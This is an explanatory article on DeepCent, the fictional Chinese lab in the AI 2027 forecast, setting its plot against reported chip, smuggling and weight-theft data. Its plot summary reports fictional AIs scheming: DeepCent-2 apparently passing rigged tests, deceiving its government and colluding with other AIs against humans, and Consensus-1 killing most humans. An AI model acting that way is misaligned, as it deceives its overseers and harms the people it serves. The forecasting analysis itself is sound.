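# DeepCent, the fictional Chinese AI lab in the AI 2027 scenario

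## What DeepCent is and what happens to it in the scenario

DeepCent is a fictional Chinese artificial intelligence company in *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, a forecast written as a month-by-month story of how AI might surpass humans. It represents whichever company leads AI development in China. Its fictional American counterpart, OpenBrain, leads the world. DeepCent is only months behind OpenBrain for most of the story, steals one of its models, and eventually builds a system that turns on the Chinese state. It also influences American decisions indirectly, because when people at OpenBrain or in the White House consider slowing down, the usual reply is that DeepCent is close behind.

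### Where the scenario comes from

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario on April 3, 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Dean worked part time, but he produced the forecasts of computing power and security behind much of the Chinese side of the plot, including DeepCent's part in it. In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland dated the first draft to early 2024.

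*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next until the story reached an ending; that version was then scrapped and the process started over. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are war games where people play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy. It is not a recommendation, and it does not endorse many of the choices its characters make in both endings. A follow-up in July 2026 recommends that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", as Axios reported in *First look* (2026).

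Lifland told AXRP that on the large matters (the timing, whether the AIs' goals go wrong, how far governments get involved), he and his co-authors tried to write down what they thought most likely. They then filled in details that they knew were individually improbable. He recalled putting the probability that the AIs end up with the specific goals in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. A Chinese competitor close behind the leader is presumably one of the large matters, and a secret treaty between two AIs in July 2028 is presumably one of the details. Lifland and his co-authors also regard their forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, and most of what DeepCent does comes after that.

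The title has caused some misunderstanding. AI 2027 added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been its authors' modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their medians were somewhat later. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, more than half of the probability can fall after the most likely year. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best human programmers was 2030.

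The forecasts have changed since then, lately by a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human ones without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches a superhuman AI researcher in August 2027 and full superintelligence in December.

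Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. They attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself, which would put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. So although the scenario's authors had come to regard its dates as early, those dates are again close to what they expect.

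### Why the company is invented

AI 2027 follows a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, to avoid singling out a real one, and uses the fictional OpenBrain for the same reason. A footnote lists DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba among the Chinese companies with strong AGI projects. The name DeepCent joins the first half of DeepSeek to the second half of Tencent.

Making DeepCent a composite also suits the plot, because by 2027 the best Chinese researchers have merged into a collective under its leadership, and it has more or less absorbed the rivals it stood in for. But no single firm's record can confirm or refute the story. Anyone comparing DeepCent with reality has to choose between looking at DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's chips or the whole Chinese industry, and the answers may differ.

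### What DeepCent lacks and what it can steal

Among the things DeepCent wants from America are model weights and algorithmic secrets. A model's weights are the numbers that make it up once training is done, and whoever holds them can run the model. They are a file of several terabytes on guarded servers, and China steals them once. Algorithmic secrets are knowledge of how to train better models. Many are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and spies supply DeepCent with a steady trickle of them. Neither kind of theft makes up for DeepCent's shortage of compute, which lasts throughout the scenario. Compute is the processing power of AI chips, and a company needs it both to train models and to run them.

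Weights become worth stealing because AI has begun to speed up AI research. AI 2027 measures this with a "progress multiplier", which is how many times faster a company's algorithms improve with AI help than with human researchers alone. In early 2026 OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5, so it makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier already accounts for the time that experiments take to run. It covers only algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more compute, which grows at its normal pace, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about 5.5 times faster, the average of 10 and 1.

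The multiplier is also relative to the progress human researchers would have made, and AI can only discover what there is to discover. If human researchers would have run into diminishing returns after five to ten years, a company with a multiplier of 100 runs into them after 18 to 37 days.

Better models speed up AI research, which in turn produces better models, so a small lead tends to grow unless the follower can get the leader's models. This gives a trailing company like DeepCent a reason to take them. In *AI 2027*, China could do research nearly 50 percent faster with the weights of Agent-1, OpenBrain's model of early 2026.

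### DeepCent's story up to the autumn of 2027

In mid-2026 DeepCent does very impressive work with too few chips. American export controls have held China back, and so has the General Secretary of the Communist Party, who has always preferred factories to software companies. Party hawks now persuade him that China cannot delay joining the race to AGI. He starts to nationalise Chinese AI research around DeepCent and gives the company the Centralized Development Zone, a secured site next to a nuclear power plant for its chips and staff.

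DeepCent's models are still weaker despite the extra chips, and in February 2027 Chinese intelligence steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's newest model. The American president retaliates by authorising cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage because China has cut the site off from outside networks and divided it up internally. DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running efficiently and uses it for research.

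The theft narrows OpenBrain's lead but doesn't eliminate it. By August, DeepCent has tested, deployed and further trained the stolen model, but it still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks compute. It has also learned the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 from the last remaining spy inside OpenBrain, whom American wiretaps then expose. After that, DeepCent has to train its own models.

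That autumn, researchers at OpenBrain find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones its developers tried to give it, and that it is working against them. DeepCent is two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The scenario splits into two endings at this decision. The committee keeps using Agent-4 in the race ending and pulls back in the slowdown ending.

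DeepCent's AI betrays the Chinese government in both endings of AI 2027. The American side's choice determines whether America's AI ends up loyal to people, but DeepCent's AI is misaligned either way. China therefore never gets a superintelligence that serves the Chinese state, despite its theft and spending.

### The race ending: DeepCent-2 joins Agent-5

Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. By early 2028, the American government trusts Agent-5 and relies on it heavily. Only DeepCent-2, the mildly superhuman Chinese model, understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it had the chance. The two systems want somewhat different things, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

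Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to develop new drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike, and offers weapons to match. The Chinese AIs make the same case to their own government about the United States. Both governments speed up the buildup by creating special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and the usual regulations do not apply. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million new robots a month.

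In 2029 America and China agree to de-escalate on terms proposed by the superintelligences. Both will replace their current AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which will run on new hardware. Officially, Consensus-1 is meant to help both countries flourish.

AI 2027 explains why two governments that do not trust each other might accept this. Each side replaces its systems gradually while the other watches. If one side reneges when the work is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already runs the treaty's AI, as well as all of its adversary's infrastructure. Hidden data centres are a poor way around this, because the treaty obliges the new AIs to hunt them down.

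The scheme works only if someone can make a superintelligence faithful to a treaty. In this ending only the AIs can do that, and they make Consensus-1 faithful to themselves instead. It inherits the distorted values of both AIs that made it and has no rival left. Life is excellent for a while, with most diseases cured and poverty ended. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds the remaining humans in its way and kills nearly all of them, in China and everywhere else, with biological weapons.

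DeepCent's AI still influences the world that follows, because its goals also went into Consensus-1. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention in a footnote that these goals may differ somewhat from Agent-4's, and that they skipped the details because "it didn't seem important".

### The slowdown ending: DeepCent-2 sells out China

The AI 2027 team wrote this ending second, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Lifland told AXRP that they tried for a while to write a version that would still work if alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its developers intend, took more than two or three months to solve. They could not make the geopolitics believable, because with a competitor as close as DeepCent, a long pause needs either a treaty or a lot of luck.

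OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and starts a new line of models, called Safer-1 to Safer-4. The first models in the line are less capable, but they reason in English that people can read. OpenBrain temporarily loses its lead because of the switch.

DeepCent knows the Americans found that Agent-4 was misaligned, and by January 2028 it suspects that its own model, DeepCent-1, is too. It can't slow down to investigate without falling behind, so it looks for a quick fix that barely reduces performance. Hundreds of experts on both sides of the Pacific claim to have one. DeepCent has even less alignment expertise than OpenBrain had the previous August, and the Party is inclined to believe good news. The Party orders the company to pick one of these fixes, and DeepCent chooses one that seems sound to everyone present.

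The remedy fails, but nobody in Beijing can tell. In February, DeepCent-1 speeds up research 150-fold, compared with 200-fold for Safer-3, and American cyberattacks now get through and slow Chinese progress by 40 percent. DeepCent-1's successor, DeepCent-2, wins the Chinese leadership's trust with good advice and a lot of persuasive evidence that it is trustworthy.

At a summit in June, American diplomats warn their counterparts that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer a set of tests, designed by Safer-4, for the Chinese to run in their own data centres. Older Chinese models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans ask whether DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged them, and how long it has been in charge of security at those data centres. The discussion ends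 there. AI 2027 does not settle whether DeepCent-2 tampered with the tests, but the model's next move shows that the result was wrong.

In July, DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 without its government's knowledge. It admits, in deniable terms, that it doesn't care about China. It wants to keep accumulating power, compute and certain kinds of information, and sees the Chinese population as an obstacle. Safer-4, whose training did succeed, bargains on behalf of its American principals. Because Safer-4 is stronger, it gets the rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with a US client government in return for a few percent more of those resources.

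Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 don't trust each other, so they need a way to enforce their bargain. They draw up a decoy treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want, to be enforced by a jointly designed AI, again called Consensus-1, and by chips that can run only that AI. Consensus-1 also secretly enforces the real agreement. Safer-4 reports the whole negotiation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy.

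Both governments sign, and over the following months they replace their chips. The consequences for China come around 2030, when pro-democracy protests spread across the country and the Party's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup leads to democratic elections, and countries begin to join a world government that uses the United Nations name but is fairly obviously controlled by the United States.

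## Mid-2026: China pools its chips and researchers behind DeepCent

When China's leaders commit to the race in mid-2026, the country has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. Some of China's chips were made in Taiwan and smuggled past American export controls. Others are older models, or domestic chips about three years behind the best. According to the footnotes to *AI 2027*, China has the equivalent of 3 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that was standard in 2023 and 2024), up from 1.5 million a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million it gained, 800,000 come from Huawei's 910C chips, 450,000 from smuggled Nvidia chips and 250,000 from weaker chips that China could import legally.

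Merging the companies takes about a year. At first they share only ideas while they finish work already under way. By the end of 2026 they share model weights and divide tasks between their data centres, so one site might train a new model while another runs experiments.

The DeepCent-led collective uses almost half of China's AI compute early on, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear plant. The remaining compute and chips are harder to redirect because many chips run recommendation algorithms for social networks or sit in small clusters scattered across the country, and companies have already committed some of the new ones to other uses. By February 2027, the CDZ has 2 million H100-equivalents, or 40 percent of China's AI compute, and draws 2 gigawatts of power. By August, DeepCent uses almost all of China's AI compute.

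### How the compute forecast reaches its shares

The scenario's figures rest on a separate forecast, Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). Dean estimates that the world's supply of AI chips was equivalent to 10 million H100s in March 2025 and will be equivalent to 100 million by December 2027. Each year, chips become about 1.35 times as efficient and manufacturers increase production about 1.65-fold, so the total grows roughly 2.25-fold. The limits on production are the supply of specialised memory and the capacity for advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors.

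Dean then divides this total by who owns the chips and, separately, by who uses them. The four largest Chinese owners (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu) had about 9 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024. Dean assumes that China also used about half of the 9 percent that belonged to the "rest of the world", because much of it was in Malaysia and Singapore. That brings China's share by use to about 14 percent.

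Dean expects China to have about 13 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2027. In 2024 Chinese companies devoted only a minority of their compute to developing AGI (Dean gives 20 percent in one place and 40 in another). By late 2027 he expects 90 percent of China's compute to go to a single national effort, which would then have about 12 percent of the world's total.

The 13 percent is less well explained than the other figures. Dean expects the four big owners' share to fall to 8 percent by 2027 and the rest of the world's to 5 percent, so his rule for 2024 would give China only 10.5 percent. Smuggling to other Chinese companies presumably makes up the difference.

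Dean expects the leading American company's share of the world's compute to rise from about 5 percent at the end of 2024 to between 15 and 20 percent, as investors pay for larger data centres. *AI 2027* uses the top of that range, giving OpenBrain 20 percent in August 2027. China has 10 percent, nearly all of it used by DeepCent. If those shares hold until December, when Dean projects a world total of 100 million H100-equivalents, OpenBrain will have 20 million and DeepCent nearly 10 million, a ratio of about 2:1.

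The White House also has a plan to take the data centres of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share to 50 percent and its lead to 5:1, and America does combine its projects in the slowdown ending. But Dean's forecast also allows for a lead much smaller than 2:1, such as 1.25:1 if the American leader has 15 percent and the Chinese project has 12.

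### Three figures for China's share

AI 2027 and related texts put China's share at 10, 12 or 15 percent, partly because they count different things. The 15 percent is an estimate covering all the advanced AI chips China had in 2024. The scenario's 12 percent covers all of China's AI compute in mid-2026, while Dean's 12 percent covers only the compute he expects China to use for AGI at the end of 2027. The 10 percent covers all of China's compute in August 2027, after its share has shrunk.

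A summary on the AI 2027 website also lists the CDZ alone as having 10 percent of the world's compute. This doesn't fit the story, in which the CDZ has 40 percent of China's compute in February 2027, or about 5 percent of the world's.

### Why the authors expect America to win

Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's reply, bases its case mainly on compute. America had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had about 15 percent, a ratio of 5:1. The AI Futures Project expected those shares to stay about the same through 2027.

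They still put China only three to six months behind, because progress depends on how much compute a single project has. When they wrote, Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. China could catch up, or even lead, if it concentrated its chips better than America did. So they assumed that China would pool 10 of its 15 percentage points of world compute while American compute stayed divided among rivals.

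The AI Futures Project assumes that China centralises almost everything by 2027, that America barely centralises at all, and that American officials continue to enforce export controls badly. It calls these assumptions conservative, meaning generous to China. If any of them is wrong, America's lead grows.

AI 2027 tentatively estimates that export controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, which were also spending about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. At those prices and spending levels, Chinese companies would be able to buy only about a sixth as much new compute as American ones.

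The AI Futures Project doubts that China can make up for this with talent, even though it has four times America's population and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. The project argues that algorithmic ideas leak between countries too quickly for a large gap to open, and that researchers need compute to test their ideas. In the project's own model, multiplying the number of researchers by 1,000, all as productive as the best humans, speeds up progress only 25-fold, so a two- to fourfold advantage in talent would make little difference. Anyone who doubts that compute limits research as tightly as the model implies has less reason to dismiss China's talent.

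The case for America also weakens with time. The authors think China may make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if America enforces its controls well. They agree that China will be in a strong position if the decisive period comes in the 2030s instead of 2027 or 2028.

### The Huawei objection

Some critics objected that Dean had ignored China's own chip industry, and his section on production does. It concentrates on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Nvidia and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix, and doesn't discuss Huawei's Ascend chips. A week after the scenario appeared, Huawei announced CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips closely enough for them to work together on one large model. Nvidia's equivalent linked 72. Running large models quickly is central to how AI speeds up research in *AI 2027*, so Huawei seemed to have removed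 one of the obstacles to a serious Chinese project.

The AI Futures Project replied that CloudMatrix needs about twice as much chip and memory area as Nvidia's system for the same performance. CloudMatrix's wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) came from TSMC and its memory from Samsung, so it might cost even more if Huawei had to use Chinese suppliers. American companies are also spending about four times as much, so a Chinese system that costs about twice as much to make does little to narrow the gap.

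The critics were right that Dean should have discussed Huawei under production. But the omission did not make his estimate of China's compute too low, because he counted domestic chips when he divided up the world's supply. The scenario's footnotes include two million Huawei 910Cs in the year to mid-2026. If anything, that was too many, because SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts Huawei's output of all Ascend chips in 2025 at 805,000.

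### China's chips up to the end of 2025

The best recent estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the US share of AI supercomputer performance at about 75 percent and China's at 15.

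Both count chips by location, whereas Dean's 13 percent includes chips that Chinese companies use abroad, so the figures are closer than they look. The lower figure matters more for the CDZ, because Beijing can't move a data centre that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia.

The scenario did well on smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two separate estimates. One is based on indictments and news reports about chips that allegedly went missing from legitimate supply chains. The other is based on the number of sellers on China's grey market and the size of their deals. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

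About 480,000 of those arrived in 2025, close to the 450,000 that *AI 2027* projected for the year to mid-2026. The 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In the scenario, China goes from 1.5 million in mid-2025 to 3 million in mid-2026, so it also has about 2 million by the end of 2025.

### Huawei's memory problem

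The 2026 estimates are worse for China. Epoch AI estimates in its report on Huawei that the company will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million, so Huawei's output will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also gives 4 percent for 2026 and projects 2 percent for 2027.

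Dean expected the whole world to produce about 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Nvidia alone nearly reaches that total, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* counts another 2 million from Google's TPUs in just the third quarter. China's supply is growing, but the rest of the world's is growing faster than Dean forecast.

Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM is enough for only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips. Half of the 1.5 million use a slower kind of memory, and about 510,000 use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before American controls took effect in December 2024 or have smuggled in since.

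The stockpile will probably run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers provided in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Huawei is more competitive at linking chips together, as the critics thought. It plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026, although distant chips in such a system share connections that can become congested. The chips themselves are weak. Huawei's best, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, so the scenario's gap of about three years was slightly favourable to China.

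### What happened to the H200s

Early in 2026, China seemed like it might not need Huawei to catch up. The American government had decided to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip far better than anything Huawei could make, and some forecasters expected H200s to provide most of China's new compute that year. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million of them would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028.

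Far fewer than three million chips arrived. Chinese customs officials initially blocked them, according to reports cited by TIME. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, after Beijing began to license imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company could buy up to about 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

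In late August, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had since sold $2.4 billion of chips there in a single quarter and then stopped (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). Nvidia has again left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

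Dean uses a price of $40,000 for an H200 with its share of the server, so $2.4 billion buys about 60,000 chips. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same processing performance, so this is about 60,000 H100-equivalents. Even at half the price, the total would be only 120,000, compared with Huawei's 880,000. H200s did reach Chinese companies, but they added little to China's compute.

China had 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei's output, the H200s and another year of smuggling at the 2025 rate would bring the total to roughly 3.4 million by the end of 2026, and other Chinese chipmakers would add some more. The scenario requires about 5 million by February 2027, so China is probably behind schedule.

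### Whether Beijing has pooled anything

Public evidence suggests that Chinese AI companies still compete. ByteDance and Tencent received their H200s separately. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are all increasing production of their own AI chips, and Epoch AI expects them to compete with Huawei for Chinese memory. DeepSeek still answers to its own investors. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* draws partly on a leaked transcript of a discussion with them.

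These companies do cooperate, but as suppliers and customers. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in preview in April 2026, for Huawei's chips. It had earlier tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepCent would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale, because its pooled chips come from several manufacturers and need different software. In *AI 2027*, the stolen Agent-2 mostly solves this within about a month.

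Beijing has done more to organise chipmaking than AI research. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts that in February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping he was leading a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies. The situation resembles China before the turning point in *AI 2027*, when the government is pushing hard on semiconductors but has not yet taken charge of the AI companies. China has also held up H200 chips at customs, which it would be unlikely to do if it were determined to gather every available chip for one project.

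The best-documented Huawei site is also much smaller than the CDZ. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and other evidence to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers in August 2026. The CDZ has about 25 times as much compute six months later. Horinger has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

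The early stages of a merger could go unnoticed, since the companies in the scenario begin by sharing ideas. A policy of sending 80 percent of new chips to one site would be much harder to hide, and the H200 deliveries suggest that no such policy exists.

Pooling matters more for DeepCent than the exact size of China's share. In Dean's forecast, the four big Chinese owners together have 8 percent of the world's compute in 2027, an average of 2 percent each. If they stay separate, a company with OpenBrain's 20 percent has about ten times as much compute as the average Chinese owner, instead of twice as much as DeepCent.

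## February 2027: the theft of Agent-2's weights

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent's models are still weaker than OpenBrain's after China pools its chips. Chinese spies have been passing on OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years, and in mid-2026 the intelligence agencies step up their plans to steal a whole model. Their hackers think they can do it with the spies' help, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. The Party's leaders can steal Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk finding OpenBrain too well defended.

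Chinese intelligence waits for a more advanced model than Agent-1, and the figures in Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) suggest that this is sensible. By December 2026, DeepCent's own models speed up its research as much as Agent-1 sped up OpenBrain's at the start of the year, so a copy of Agent-1 stolen in the summer would soon have been of little use. Agent-2, by contrast, triples OpenBrain's rate of progress when it arrives in January 2027.

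### How well OpenBrain protects its models

Whether it is better to wait depends on how quickly OpenBrain's security improves. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has a scale of five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a company can keep out. In Dean's adaptation of the scale to model weights, a company has reached a level if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping that kind of attacker from stealing its best model within two months.

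| Level | Attacker the company can keep out | Attacker's budget | When OpenBrain reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur hackers | Up to $1,000 | Before the story begins |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Before the story begins |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups and hostile insiders | Up to $1 million | Mid-2026 |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million | May 2027 |
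| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | December 2027 |

OpenBrain starts 2026 with the security of a typical fast-growing technology company. By the middle of the year it can keep out criminal gangs, but not a government that makes stealing the weights a top priority and assigns a thousand specialists to it. Dean expects moving from SL3 to SL5 to take about a year, even with the US government's full help, so Beijing can wait several months without losing its chance.

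OpenBrain is slow to improve its security for commercial reasons. Dean argues that in 2025 companies gain more from letting many researchers work with the weights than from locking them away. Reaching SL3 means restricting the fast internet connections out of their data centres, and he expects them to accept that only in 2026, when their models speed up research enough to be worth protecting.

Dean starts from his estimates of real companies' security in December 2024. He puts OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2, assuming that about 1,000 of their employees worked with model weights, and thinks Google might have been at SL3. He forecast that the leading companies would reach SL3 in 2026, but his estimates are an outsider's guesses from two years ago, so they can't show whether that happened.

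He also polled people at AI security workshops. Of the 27 who answered in November 2024, 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. Seventeen thought no company would reach SL5 without government help and a legal requirement or strong incentive. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most security professionals do, but the poll shows that many people who work on the problem expected the kind of theft the scenario describes.

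### How the theft happens

In February 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the American government. Officials are most interested in its hacking ability. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. Someone suggests nationalising the company, but the President's advisers oppose it, and he instead adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense.

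The new requirements come too late to prevent the theft. China's leaders recognise how important Agent-2 is and order its weights stolen. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours and relies on an insider's access. Early one morning, a copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer and alerts OpenBrain's leaders, who tell the White House. Russia is also trying to steal the model, but it started too late and infiltrated the wrong places.

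China has many insiders it could use. According to the footnotes to AI 2027, 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do, and several of them are spies. Many of the spies are acting under coercion, for example because they have family in China. Dean estimates that 20 of the 2,000 OpenBrain employees with access to important secrets are leaking them at the end of 2026. He starts from a rate of 0.5 percent in 2024, which he considers roughly consistent with the Manhattan Project, and doubles it to account for governments' growing attention to AI.

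In the scenario, the White House learns of the theft almost immediately, which is fairly optimistic. In a smaller poll of ten workshop participants, the average estimate was a 47 percent chance that the American government would learn within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. Beijing expects only one chance because it assumes OpenBrain will notice. If OpenBrain hadn't noticed, it would have had less reason to tighten its security, and China could have tried again.

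### What DeepCent gains from Agent-2

With the weights, DeepCent can use Agent-2 without paying to train it. Dean estimates that DeepCent's progress multiplier rises only from 1.15 to 1.5 during 2026, but with Agent-2 it reaches 4 by April 2027, two months after the theft. That is higher than the threefold speed-up Agent-2 first gave OpenBrain, presumably because the model keeps improving with further training.

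But OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 2 to 5 over the same four months. DeepCent's multiplier goes from three-quarters of OpenBrain's before the theft to four-fifths afterwards, so the theft mainly keeps DeepCent from falling much further behind.

DeepCent's copy also becomes outdated almost immediately, because OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day. In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain develop Agent-3. DeepCent has about half as much compute as OpenBrain, so it can run fewer copies and test fewer of their ideas. By August, DeepCent's multiplier is 10 and OpenBrain's is 25.

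Leaked algorithmic secrets help DeepCent less directly than the weights do, because it must train its own model to use them. That takes researchers and chips, so Russia gets little benefit from the secrets it steals because it has no serious AGI project. The weights are useful as soon as DeepCent can run them, but they don't include instructions for building the next model.

Secrets are also much harder to protect than weights. Dean considers a leak of one kilobyte of text a month, less than a page, to be serious, and about 1,000 employees at a leading company could probably reproduce important ideas from memory. He therefore rates security for secrets separately. In August 2027, OpenBrain has reached SL4 for weights but is still at SL3 for secrets. It improves its security partly by cutting the number of people with access from 2,000 to 200, which it can do because AI now does most of the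 research.

### Why China doesn't steal Agent-3 or Agent-4

After the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The team can't cut off every data centre, because those training a model need to exchange weights quickly, but it closes most outside connections and monitors the rest. By May, another theft like the first would take more than three months, because Agent-3 is about 10 terabytes and OpenBrain has limited how fast data can leave. A top-priority Chinese operation might still succeed, but American intelligence agencies are confident they would detect it in advance.

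One reader called it naive to think that China could steal weights only once or twice, since it already has insiders who know OpenBrain's systems and might also be able to recover much of a model's ability from its outputs. One of the scenario's authors agreed that a theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was very plausible and recalled that the choice had been a toss-up. He and his co-authors settled on a single theft because they thought that OpenBrain and the government could quickly make a second theft slower and harder, and that China, only two or three months behind, had too little to gain from it.

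The second reason is weak. At its August pace, OpenBrain makes about four years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months, so catching up by two months would help DeepCent a great deal.

The limits on outgoing data are a better reason, but they aren't sufficient either. If China began copying Agent-3 in May and needed a little over three months, it would finish in August or September, when DeepCent still relies on a version of Agent-2. Dean also expects the best models to shrink from 10 terabytes in April 2027 to 5 in December, which would make them faster to copy. The scenario therefore depends heavily on American agencies noticing the preparations.

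Another participant in the discussion, who had commented on the scenario before publication, thought China would probably have stolen a later model too. They had become less confident in upload limits because developers were moving towards smaller models that get more of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. A thief might be able to capture what that training adds without taking the whole file. The participant still found a single theft plausible, because there is time for only a few months-long operations before AI becomes extremely powerful, and OpenBrain has only three main models to steal before its security becomes very good in December.

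### Real thefts up to December 2026

The scenario's theft is still two months away, so events can't yet confirm or refute it. No theft of a leading American model's weights appears to have become public. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a company might not notice a theft or might not disclose it.

The best-known prosecution involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing files in 2022, while a Chinese technology startup was recruiting him. He took thousands of pages of confidential information, including plans for the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

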